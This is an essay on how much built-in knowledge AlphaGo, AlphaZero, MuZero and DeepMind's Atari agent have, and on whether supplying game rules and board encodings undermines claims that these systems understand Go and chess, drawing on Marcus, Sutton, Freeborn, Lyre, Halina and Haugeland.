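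"Without human knowledge" and "tabula rasa" also make different claims, though DeepMind used them together. AlphaGo learned from records of human games, which count as experience in Marcus's formula. Replacing them with self-play therefore changes the source of the experience but leaves a, r and k as they were. A program with no innate knowledge of Go could learn everything from human players, and a program that played only against itself could still rely on a great deal of built-in Go theory. AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo in both its source of experience and its built-in knowledge of Go.

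### Ideas and faculties

*Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (Buckner, 2023) traces the blank slate metaphor to Aristotle, who compared the mind to the wax tablets that students wrote on and melted smooth to reuse. It later became associated with the English philosopher John Locke. Buckner argues that Locke meant only that people are born without ideas. Locke thought they were born with faculties, such as memory and the ability to combine ideas. A mind with no structure at all would learn nothing from experience.

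Buckner therefore thinks Marcus applies the wrong standard. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from experience, can accept innate machinery if it is domain-general, meaning that it works on many kinds of problem. A memory that can store any experience is domain-general, whereas a mechanism that responds only to flies, and only by darting out the tongue, is domain-specific. On this view, empiricists and their opponents now disagree about how many innate parts a mind needs and how specialised those parts are.

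By this standard, a blank-slate agent could include tree search. Buckner accepts tree search if it applies equally well to a wide range of other problems, and there is good evidence that it does. MuZero used the same kind of search for board games and Atari games, and Silver and Barreto's *Simulation-based Search* reports that such methods are widely used for real-world planning. Convolution is also useful well beyond games. Buckner is more suspicious of convolutional layers configured specifically for Go, but their design came from image recognition, so the clearest Go-specific part is the match between the input and the 19-by-19 board.

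A chess simulator is no help in Go, and the nine output planes for underpromotion have no use outside chess. *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (Long, 2024) defines the two sides much as Buckner does. A nativist system starts with some domain-specific features, while an empiricist system starts with only general ones. By these definitions, AlphaZero as a whole is nativist, however much strategy it learns afterwards. Its network alone is much closer to the empiricist end, though its input and output layers still fit one game.

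AlphaZero's built-in simulator of the rules serves partly as an environment and partly as something like innate knowledge. When it carries out the chosen move and returns the result, it acts as the environment. A child learning chess also has a real board and an adult who corrects illegal moves and announces checkmate, and nobody calls these innate to the child. But during the search, the simulator also works out the exact consequences of thousands of moves that nobody plays, which a child has to do in their head. This second use resembles innate knowledge, and DeepMind removed it in MuZero.

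### The comparison with the Atari agent

DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent is Marcus's main evidence that the extra structure mattered. It learned to estimate how many points each joystick action would eventually bring, and chose the action with the highest estimate. Marcus lists four ways it was closer to a blank slate than the Go programs. It had no game rules. Its only inputs were the pixels on the screen and the score, and its only outputs were the possible positions of a joystick with a fire button. It had nothing like the rotated and reflected positions that AlphaGo Zero trained on. Most importantly, in his view, it had no tree search.

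Marcus had no test of this agent on Go. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it, failed and not reported the failure, but his only evidence was how easy the attempt would have been. The assumption that the agent would fall well short is still reasonable. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that model-free methods, which learn values or actions without using a model to look ahead, were still far behind in chess and Go.

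The Go programs also came later, trained on far more hardware and generated their own opponents, so comparing the two kinds of program can't isolate the effect of the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, the model-free method that the 2015 agent had used, and turned off the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The modified agent matched the final score of R2D2, the leading model-free agent, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and its final score was far lower than MuZero's.

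This supports Marcus's claim that search adds a lot, but contradicts his claim in the same paper that tree search was "of little value" in the Atari games because short-term tactics were enough. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned faster when it ran more simulations per move during training. Once trained, it played the Atari games well even without looking ahead, so search seems to have helped mostly by providing better examples to learn from. If one search procedure helps with both Go and Ms. Pac-Man, it looks more like the general faculty that Buckner allows than like innate knowledge of board games.

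Marcus also predicted that a system able to play both Atari games and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either existing system. MuZero played both within two years. It needed more built in than the Atari agent had, including the search and an architecture for learning a model. But it needed less than AlphaZero in the respect critics had objected to most, because it had no simulator inside the search tree. DeepMind did make some adjustments for the video games, such as extra layers to shrink the screen image and 50 simulations per move instead of 800. Marcus was wrong about the rules, but right that one system would have to combine parts from different designs.

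The Atari results also show a disadvantage of starting with so little knowledge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must take a long series of correct actions before scoring any points, so an agent that explores more or less at random gets almost no feedback. Human testers averaged 4,753 points, while MuZero scored zero. People recognise the keys and ladders on the screen and can guess what they are for. But they learn this from life, so their advantage isn't evidence of innate knowledge, and two model-free agents scored over 2,000 without that advantage.

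### Learning a new game

People can quickly learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. Marcus notes that the Go programs had "no capacity for learning such rules" and depended on programmers to supply them. The programs also couldn't say whether the board was symmetrical, count the stones, or play to lose territory on purpose, as a human Go player can, and each could play on only one size of board.

AlphaZero had the rules built in, and each of its networks was made for one board size. MuZero has since learned how moves change a game, and KataGo has trained one network on many board sizes, so neither limit is inherent in the method.

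MuZero learns the rules of a game more slowly than a person can. For each board game, DeepMind ran its self-play on 1,000 TPUs, and the training program drew its examples from the most recent million games. An adult can explain how the chess pieces move in a few minutes, but MuZero can't use such an explanation. What it learns about chess also doesn't carry over to shogi, for which DeepMind trained it separately with a different encoding. MuZero therefore shows that these agents can learn rules, but not that they can learn them as people do.

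Systems that receive a written description of a game come closer to how people learn one. The closest are language models that write simulators from an English rulebook, but they have already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so they are even further from a blank slate in DeepMind's sense.

MuZero also kept the tree search. Marcus argues that DeepMind's reliance on it supports linguists such as Noam Chomsky, who hold that children can't learn language without innate machinery for handling trees. This inference is weak because a game tree branches into possible futures, whereas the tree of a sentence shows which words belong together, so needing one is little evidence of needing the other. Marcus himself thinks people probably learn to search game trees by combining more basic abilities, such as a sense of time and cause.

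Strong play doesn't always require search, either, as the chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues tested plays without it. But the transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which come from search, so it doesn't show that a program could become that strong from scratch without searching at any stage.

### Whether evolution counts as learning

Marcus thinks one of the weakest replies to arguments for innate structure is the common claim that evolution is itself a kind of learning. On this view, our ancestors acquired whatever people are now born with over millions of years, so perhaps everything ultimately comes from experience. Marcus objects that this stretches "learning" to cover any change over time, which would make rock formations a product of learning too. He writes that evolution is a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge, not an alternative to having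 it. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, he complains of someone who told him that the structure of the hand was learned.

He is right about the word "learning." A foal that can walk soon after birth hasn't learned to walk, whatever happened to its ancestors. But Long's argument doesn't depend on calling evolution learning. Long sees evolution as a compelling argument that engineers don't have to build domain-specific knowledge into an AI system for it to reach human level. Evolution produced minds that can handle objects and language without an engineer to supply ideas about either, so supplying such knowledge by hand can't be the only way to produce them.

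A small part of AlphaGo Zero's innate structure came from earlier training. DeepMind tuned its search settings using a network from a preliminary training run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The 40-day run therefore started with a random network but with search settings chosen partly using earlier networks. Those settings were innate to the final program in Marcus's sense, though no human player had supplied them. Being innate is therefore different from being supplied by people who know Go, though participants in the debate often conflate the two.

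Long also rejects a common argument for the necessity of innate knowledge. Children seem to hear too little speech to learn grammar by general learning alone, so nativists infer that they are born with some knowledge of it. This inference doesn't apply well to AI because a program can have far more data. A professional who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, while AlphaGo Zero played millions in three days. For the same reason, AlphaGo Zero's success is little evidence about what human players are born with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* describes a similar current debate about large language models, which centers on the idea that they have no language-specific knowledge before training.

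Even when something can be learned, learning it isn't necessarily the best plan. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which is better off already having some abilities than learning them from mistakes that could kill it. Long describes a trade-off between encoding structure directly and letting a system learn or evolve it.

### What is worth building in

The best-known case for building in less comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In Sutton's account of 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly put their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods that could use more computing power. Two of his main examples are chess and Go, where researchers spent years encoding human understanding so that their programs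 could search less. The programs that eventually won relied on massive search in chess, and on search combined with learning in Go.

Sutton and Marcus discuss much the same history but classify tree search differently. Marcus considers it the most important piece of innate structure in the Go programs, while Sutton considers search and learning the two general methods that researchers should keep. Sutton thinks they should leave out the content of human thought, including simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry. Marcus proposed building in objects and locations, as well as translational invariance, the assumption behind convolution that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Sutton isn't entirely consistent about translational invariance, because he praises modern vision systems for using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and those are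 assumptions about space.

The game programs mostly fit Sutton's account. AlphaZero succeeded without using Go's symmetries. Designed features helped KataGo and the WallGo agents, but computing power or network size was limited in those cases, and Sutton would expect human knowledge to help under such limits. The evidence is weaker for his stronger claim that built-in knowledge eventually limits a program, since even AlphaGo Zero's win over Master can't be attributed to its lack of designed features.

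The lesson also applies poorly to the rules. The rules of chess define the game, so they can't be wrong in the way a programmer's estimate of a bishop's value can. A program that can't revise a wrong estimate will play worse, but a correct simulator doesn't become a handicap as computers get faster. MuZero's success without a simulator in its search is impressive, but it isn't evidence that someone who already has the rules should discard them.

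Buckner thinks the lesson still allows for built-in structure. He suggests that good structure lets a system turn more computing power into better performance. Tree search does this in Go, where both AlphaZero and MuZero got stronger when given more time per move. Long thinks empiricism is the more practical route to capable AI, because methods that use large amounts of data and computation have repeatedly outperformed hand-encoded knowledge.

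Six years after his essay, Sutton returned to the subject with David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) place AlphaZero in an "era of simulation", when agents mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. They write that this approach didn't carry over to open-ended real-world problems. Marcus gave a similar warning in 2018, that AlphaZero's methods might suit only games like chess and Go, which have two players, no chance and no hidden information.

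Marcus expected each new kind of problem to need its own innate parts, such as geometry for understanding scenes and a grasp of other minds for social tasks. Silver and Sutton instead want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results and a world model that the agent keeps correcting.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, didn't start from a blank slate. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Human proofs made up about a thousandth of the total, but training began with them, as AlphaGo's began with human games. The proving system has a role like that of AlphaZero's simulator, because people wrote it in advance and it applies the rules of logic exactly.

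### The five agents compared

Marcus describes DeepMind's work on Go as a "reductive" strategy of building a program that performs as well as possible, then removing innate parts to find out which ones it needs. MuZero, which came after his paper, continued in that direction. The Atari agent is older than the other four programs in the table, yet has the least built in.

| Agent | Rules in the search | Board encoding | Move encoding | Human games | Tree search |
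|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | 48 planes, most of them handcrafted Go features | One entry per point | Yes, then self-play | Yes, with playouts |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Yes | 17 planes: recent stones and colour to move | 361 points and a pass | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Yes | Planes designed for each game, 119 in chess | List designed for each game, 4,672 in chess | No | Yes |
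| MuZero (2019) | Only legal moves at the root and turn order | Similar to AlphaZero's for board games, screen images and past actions for Atari | Similar to AlphaZero's for board games, 18 joystick actions for Atari | No | Yes, over latent states |
| Atari agent (2015) | No search | Screen pixels | Joystick and fire button | No | No |

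## Whether built-in rules count against understanding

The built-in rules also figure in an argument about whether AlphaZero understands the games it plays. It has three steps:

1. Designers supplied the rules and the board.
2. To understand a domain, one must have worked out its basic structure oneself.
3. So AlphaZero doesn't understand its games.

### People who are told the rules

The requirement in step 2 is false as it stands. Nearly every chess player learned the rules from someone else. Vladimir Kramnik was presumably taught how a knight moves rather than working it out by watching games, and nobody thinks he understands chess any less for it. The requirement would also exclude a mathematician who learned the axioms from a textbook.

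A defender of the argument could argue for a weaker requirement, that understanding a game takes the ability to apply its basic structure oneself, wherever that structure came from. A person who is told the rules can do this in new positions. This requirement is more plausible, but the agent meets it, because the simulator is part of the agent and applies the rules without error.

The weaker requirement might still exclude the network on its own. But then the claim that designers supplied everything is only partly true, because the network had to learn which piece makes which move.

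The argument also treats the rules and the game as one thing. The rules of Go define when a group is captured but not which groups are in danger, and a player needs to know both. If the argument worked, it would show only that AlphaZero doesn't understand the rules.

Discovery is good evidence of understanding, which makes step 2 tempting, but understanding need not require it. Othello-GPT must have computed the colours of the discs, whereas AlphaZero's network may just be passing on its input. But if discovery were required, the Othello-GPT trained on random games would be a better candidate for understanding than AlphaZero, although it never learned to choose winning moves over losing ones.

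### Whether superhuman play is enough

Other people argue that AlphaZero does understand the game, because it plays better than any human and nobody could play that well without understanding the game.

Noughts and crosses provides a simple test. Let V(s) be the result of position s for the player to move, assuming best play by both sides. If the game is over, V(s) is the actual result. Otherwise,

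V(s) = max over legal moves of −V(s′)

where s′ is the position after the move. There are at most 9! = 362,880 ways to fill the board, so a computer can try them all in moments. The resulting program never loses. It contains the rules and this formula, with no concept of a fork (a move that creates two threats at once), though it will play one when the search finds a win that way. With unlimited time, the same procedure would play perfect Go.

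Perfect play doesn't require knowing anything about a game beyond its rules. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the similar point that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations".

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known version of this objection in 1981, with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue evaluated over 100 million positions per second using formulas based on grandmasters' knowledge, and Lyre concludes that it didn't really play chess. That conclusion seems hasty, because a table contains only the answers someone has entered, whereas Deep Blue found moves in positions its programmers had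 never seen. Lyre thinks the objection is much less plausible for AlphaGo, because AlphaGo learned.

The network's play without search is better evidence of understanding than the full agent's results. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was about as strong as the program that beat the European champion. It can't have been looking up its moves, because its 29 million training games, at no more than 722 moves each, contained at most 21 billion positions, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. It must have learned regularities that apply to new positions. But KataGo, another superhuman Go program, misjudges circular groups, a weakness that a strong amateur can learn to exploit, so a program can get excellent results and still have a serious gap in its understanding.

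### Understanding as having a model

Freeborn proposes an account of understanding meant to cover machines as well as people. On this account, an agent understands a property of some target system to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to the target.
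- The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler understood more, because he could derive the same positions from an elliptical orbit, and Isaac Newton understood still more, because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

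Freeborn separates understanding from memorising by asking whether the model compresses the data:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) is the length of a description of the model, and L(D | H) is the length of what the model leaves unexplained. A lookup table doesn't shorten the description of the data. A further test is robustness, meaning the agent's predictions should stay the same when someone changes features of the situation that don't affect the property.

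In one experiment, Freeborn trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data covered 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others, as a memorised table would. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, and its outputs were by then organised around the sum of the two numbers. The network had moved from memorising to understanding without any new data.

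Freeborn doesn't discuss AlphaZero, but the conditions are easy to apply to it one property at a time.

| Property | What tracks it in AlphaZero | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Which moves are legal | Simulator, and roughly the network | Exactly, in the simulator |
| The position after a move | Simulator | Exactly |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | Network's activations | Easier for a probe to read there than in the input |
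| Who will win | Network's value, improved by search | Very well overall, with possible gaps in unusual positions |

The condition about deriving limits what the checkmate result proves. Freeborn counts a probe that researchers train afterwards as evidence of what information the network contains, but not as part of the agent's own ability. AlphaZero outputs only moves and expected results, so its information about checkmate threats contributes to its understanding only if the network uses that information to produce those outputs. McGrath and colleagues measured correlations, which don't establish whether it does.

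AlphaZero meets the four conditions for understanding legal moves as well as any system could, because the conditions don't depend on who wrote the model. But by the same reasoning, the code that rejects illegal moves on a chess website understands which moves are legal, and the noughts-and-crosses program understands who is winning, since a few lines of code generate every answer. Freeborn calls the account "thin" and doesn't claim that it captures the everyday concept. Anyone who finds these results absurd thinks understanding requires more than a good model, and would have to say what else it requires.

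### Whether a designed encoding can serve as the bridge

AlphaZero's network computes with arrays of numbers. These numbers are about chess only because hand-written code converts positions into input planes and the network's outputs into moves. If a link between the numbers and the game counted only when the agent had discovered it itself, AlphaZero wouldn't have one.

Freeborn allows engineers to build the bridge, as long as it belongs to the agent. They must fix it before use, rather than choose an interpretation afterwards that makes the agent look successful. It must also run automatically and contribute to the agent's ability to turn situations into outputs. Freeborn adds a stronger requirement that the bridge and the learned part work together as one reliable whole. AlphaZero's encoding meets all these requirements. DeepMind fixed it before training, and the program applies it to every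 position the network evaluates.

The designers' role matters more to how much credit the network deserves. Freeborn trained two systems on Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted the planet's position in the sky as a curve over time. The other had to explain the observations with an elliptical orbit. It estimated the eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. The second system has the better model, but it started with Kepler's main discovery built in. Freeborn concedes it is debatable how far this counts as understanding by the learned part.

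AlphaGo's ladder planes raise the same problem, because hand-written code had already worked out whether the chased stones would escape. AlphaZero's input planes contain no such answers. The closest are the counts of repetitions and of moves without progress, and the network still has to learn why those matter. AlphaZero's network therefore deserves more credit for its knowledge of strategy than Freeborn's second system does for the ellipse.

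### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems acquire real understanding, but usually as a patchwork of regularities that each work in some situations, instead of a few principles that work everywhere. Training rewards anything that improves predictions, so once a patchwork predicts well, there is little pressure to replace it with something more general. Freeborn compares the result to what the philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a "monstrous" theory, in which evidence for one part doesn't support the others.

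If this is right, an irrelevant change to a position should sometimes cause a large error, because a different patch then applies. Lan and colleagues in effect tested this by adding two pointless stones to positions, which often led KataGo to play a losing move.

The failed attempts to repair KataGo are even stronger evidence that it lacks one general method for judging whether groups are safe. If it had such a method, correcting it on some circular groups should have helped with others, but Tseng and colleagues found that new attackers could still beat the retrained versions. Lomasov and colleagues' chess probes became less accurate on shuffled starting positions, which suggests a similar lack of generality, but less clearly, because the probes themselves may have failed to transfer.

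Other results count against the hypothesis, at least as a claim about all networks. The addition network ended up with a single rule for every pair of numbers. The Othello-GPT trained on random games gave nearly the same continuations whenever two games had reached the same position. One KataGo network plays on many board sizes. Freeborn accepts such exceptions and suggests that they require both pressure towards simplicity during training and a simple regularity for the network to find.

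AlphaZero's loss penalizes large parameters through the term c‖θ‖², which is the kind of pressure the addition network needed. In Go, a short rule defines liberties, but there may be no short rule that determines which groups survive against best play. If there isn't, even an ideal player with limited search would need something of a patchwork of narrower rules.

The exceptions also make the hypothesis hard to refute. Researchers could test it by finding a weakness, training the network on a few examples of it, and then trying positions that look different but pose the same problem. If the errors disappeared there too, the network would probably have a general method that needed adjusting. If they remained, the hypothesis would gain support. So far the evidence on repairs comes from KataGo, and AlphaZero could differ.

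Freeborn points out that human understanding is often fractured too. Go players have a proverb that the second line from the edge is "the route to defeat", but AlphaGo introduced a successful sequence that plays there repeatedly. The proverb was a good guide in the positions people usually reached. KataGo's mistakes don't show that it has no understanding of Go, any more than the proverb's exceptions show that professionals had none before 2016.

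### Grounding in the world

Some philosophers think a good internal model isn't enough for understanding. The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every symbol leads only to more symbols. To mean something, the symbols have to connect at some point to something other than symbols, a connection philosophers call grounding.

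Lyre, a philosopher at the University of Magdeburg, distinguishes three kinds of grounding. A symbol has functional grounding if it plays a definite role in a system of rules, as a knight does in chess. It has referential grounding if it refers to something in the world, as "tree" does. Social grounding comes from taking part in a shared practice.

AlphaZero has functional grounding, and so does MuZero, which learned much of what the moves do. Othello-GPT's internal representations of the discs also play the right functional role, since editing them changes the moves it predicts. None of these systems has referential grounding, but Lyre gives the best reply to anyone who thinks this matters, which is that the pieces don't refer to anything outside the game. A person can fully understand the knight in chess without knowing anything about horses.

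Social grounding is harder to dismiss. Lyre draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a god creating an exact copy of part of England that lasts two minutes. One of its inhabitants goes through the same motions as an English mathematician doing a calculation. Wittgenstein doubted that this person is calculating, because there is no surrounding practice of mathematics. Lyre writes that, on this view, AlphaGo doesn't play Go because it doesn't share in the public practice of the game.

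One could object that AlphaGo did take part in professional Go. It played Lee Sedol in public under agreed rules, professionals studied its moves, and the Korean Go Association awarded it the highest professional rank. Wittgenstein's followers could answer that a tennis ball machine takes part in tennis practice without playing tennis.

Lyre grants translation programs indirect social grounding because they learn from texts that people wrote. By that standard, the original AlphaGo also had some, since it learned from human games. So does Karvonen's chess network, which learned from games on Lichess. AlphaGo Zero didn't use human games, but it is still linked to human Go through its simulator, in which programmers wrote down the rules that players share. If social grounding is necessary, built-in rules count in favour of understanding.

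### Understanding that extends beyond one game

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists use for animals. In one experiment, ravens saw food hanging from a perch on a long string. Some pulled up a length of string, held it with a foot and repeated this until they reached the food, apparently without trial and error. Psychologists who call this insight usually mean that the animal can simulate actions before taking them and reason about general properties of objects, such as whether they are rigid or connected.

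Halina thinks AlphaGo has the first ability. Its tree search tries out moves without committing to them, including moves its training didn't favour. But AlphaGo lacks the second, since its inputs and training fit only standard Go on a 19-by-19 board. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. A human player can adjust to this after hearing the rule once, but AlphaGo can't.

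The same verdict applies to AlphaZero and presumably to MuZero, although of the two Halina discusses only AlphaZero. MuZero simulates moves with a learned model, but what it learns about chess doesn't help it play Go. A model trained on move lists has equally narrow knowledge, and it does worse because it has no separate search for trying out moves.

When an agent fails at a new variant, the main cause is its trained network, which is harder to change than the built-in rules. A programmer could add the corner bonus to the simulator with a small change, and the search would then score finished games correctly. But the network would keep valuing corners as before until DeepMind retrained it.

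The best objection to Halina's standard is that it is for insight in general, and understanding one game may require less. A chess master with no practical sense still understands chess. Halina allows for something like this, arguing that AlphaGo creatively changed how people think about Go, even without general understanding. But the objection only partly succeeds, because someone who couldn't say how play would change if the corners were worth more would seem to have a limited grasp of why the usual strategies work.

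### Commitment to the rules

The philosopher John Haugeland held that chess players need a commitment to the rules that no amount of skill can replace. Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that, on this view, players need the skill to recognise and move the pieces, and the skill to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules. Being committed to the rules means insisting that play conform to them. If a rook turns up on a square it couldn't have reached, a player looks for the mistake and corrects it, or else gives up the game.

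AlphaZero has a counterpart to both skills. Its encoding identifies the pieces, and its simulator separates legal moves from illegal ones. But the legal-move mask makes illegal play impossible, which is different from refusing to play illegally. Pagondiotis and Haugeland discuss this difference in the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. Haugeland argues that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, while a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule.

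MuZero is no more committed to the rules than AlphaZero. Its search can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended, and the search tree has no check for either. Othello-GPT can actually output an illegal move, but it doesn't detect or retract it, so being able to break a rule is not enough for commitment.

For Haugeland, it matters that the rules came from people. He distinguishes original meaning from derivative meaning, which a thing has only because something else gave it that meaning. A printed chess diagram has derivative meaning, and he would probably say the same of the input planes that encode the board for AlphaZero. But learning the rules wouldn't give the planes original meaning, because that requires an agent that cares whether it is right, which Haugeland calls "giving a damn".

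A cheat is a good counterexample to the claim that understanding a game requires commitment to its rules. Someone who moves a piece while the opponent looks away isn't committed to the rules, but has to understand them well to know which move would help and whether anyone will notice. Haugeland could answer that the cheat isn't really playing chess. He may be right, but that would make commitment a condition of playing a game rather than of understanding it, and AlphaZero could then understand chess without playing it in his sense.

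Jackman objects that Haugeland makes basic standards true by definition, so that we could never discover we were wrong about them. This is a problem for our beliefs about cats, since cats might turn out to be robots, but it is less of a problem for chess, where changing the rules does produce a different game.

| Requirement | AlphaZero | MuZero | Model trained on move lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional role (Lyre) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses its internal board |
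| Social practice (Lyre) | Only through rules that people wrote | Only through rules that people wrote | Indirectly, if it learned from human games |
| Trying out moves in advance (Halina) | Yes, with exact rules | Yes, with a learned model | No separate search |
| General understanding (Halina) | No | No | No |
| Commitment (Haugeland) | No | No | No |

AlphaZero and MuZero have the same answer in every row, apart from the kind of model they search with. So whether a program learned its rules or received them makes little difference to any of these requirements.

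### Scrambling the board

Another premise of the argument at the start was that designers supplied the board. To see what that involves, suppose DeepMind had shuffled the points of the Go board before giving positions to the network, using the same shuffle every time. A stone at a given point would always appear at the same new place in the input planes. The network's move probabilities would follow the same shuffled order, and the program would reverse the shuffle before passing them to the search. The simulator would still use the ordinary board, so the rules, the legal moves and the winner of every game would stay the same.

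On a 3-by-3 board, the shuffle might look like this:

```
Simulator's board      Network's input

     1 2 3                  7 4 9
     4 5 6                  2 6 1
     7 8 9                  5 3 8
```

A stone on point 5 has its liberties at 2, 4, 6 and 8. On the simulator's board, a 3-by-3 filter centred on the stone covers all four. In the shuffled input, the filter centred on 5 covers 2 and 6 but misses 4 and 8. It also covers 3, which is not a liberty.

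In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every input:

hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

If the shuffle moves input i to place σ(i), the network can move the weight wⱼᵢ there too and compute exactly what it did before. The starting weights are random, so no arrangement of the inputs has an advantage. Trained from scratch, the network would learn just as well with the shuffle as without it. (If someone shuffled the board after training, its play would collapse, because its weights would be in the wrong places.)

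A convolutional network would lose a great deal if the points in its input were randomly shuffled. A 19-by-19 board has 684 pairs of neighbouring points, and only about seven would still be neighbours after the shuffle. Former neighbours would be about nine steps apart on average, counting a diagonal move as one step, so information from one would need about nine layers to reach the other. The filters' shared weights would also help little, because one point's liberty might now lie five columns to the right and another's seven rows down, and no single filter could detect both.

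AlphaGo Zero's network might still learn to play, because it had enough layers to combine information from distant points. But it would have to learn separately for each part of the board what it normally learns once, and it would probably be much weaker after the same training. Marcus made a related prediction in 2018, writing that he would be "astonished" if a version without convolution or some substitute did as well in comparable training time.

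The planes alone therefore don't give a network the geometry of the board. A fully connected network receives them as a list of numbers and has to learn from games which points are neighbours. Designers build the geometry into the network only when they combine planes laid out like the board with filters that treat nearby entries as related. The simulator has its own copy of the geometry, which it uses to count liberties, and the shuffle doesn't affect that copy.

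Othello-GPT already works under these conditions, since shuffling the numbers that stand for its squares would make no difference to how well it learns.

On Freeborn's account, the shuffled encoding is a perfectly good bridge because it is stable and automatic. But Freeborn also stresses that the choice of encoding largely determines what a system can come to understand. Here, two equally accurate encodings would probably produce very different players.

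Understanding Go doesn't seem to require working out the structure of the board oneself. If it did, a fully connected network would have a better claim to understand Go than a convolutional one that chose the same moves and made the same mistakes, which is hard to believe. Human players also rely on seeing at a glance which stones are next to each other, which they could do before anyone taught them Go, and they would be nearly helpless with the shuffled board.
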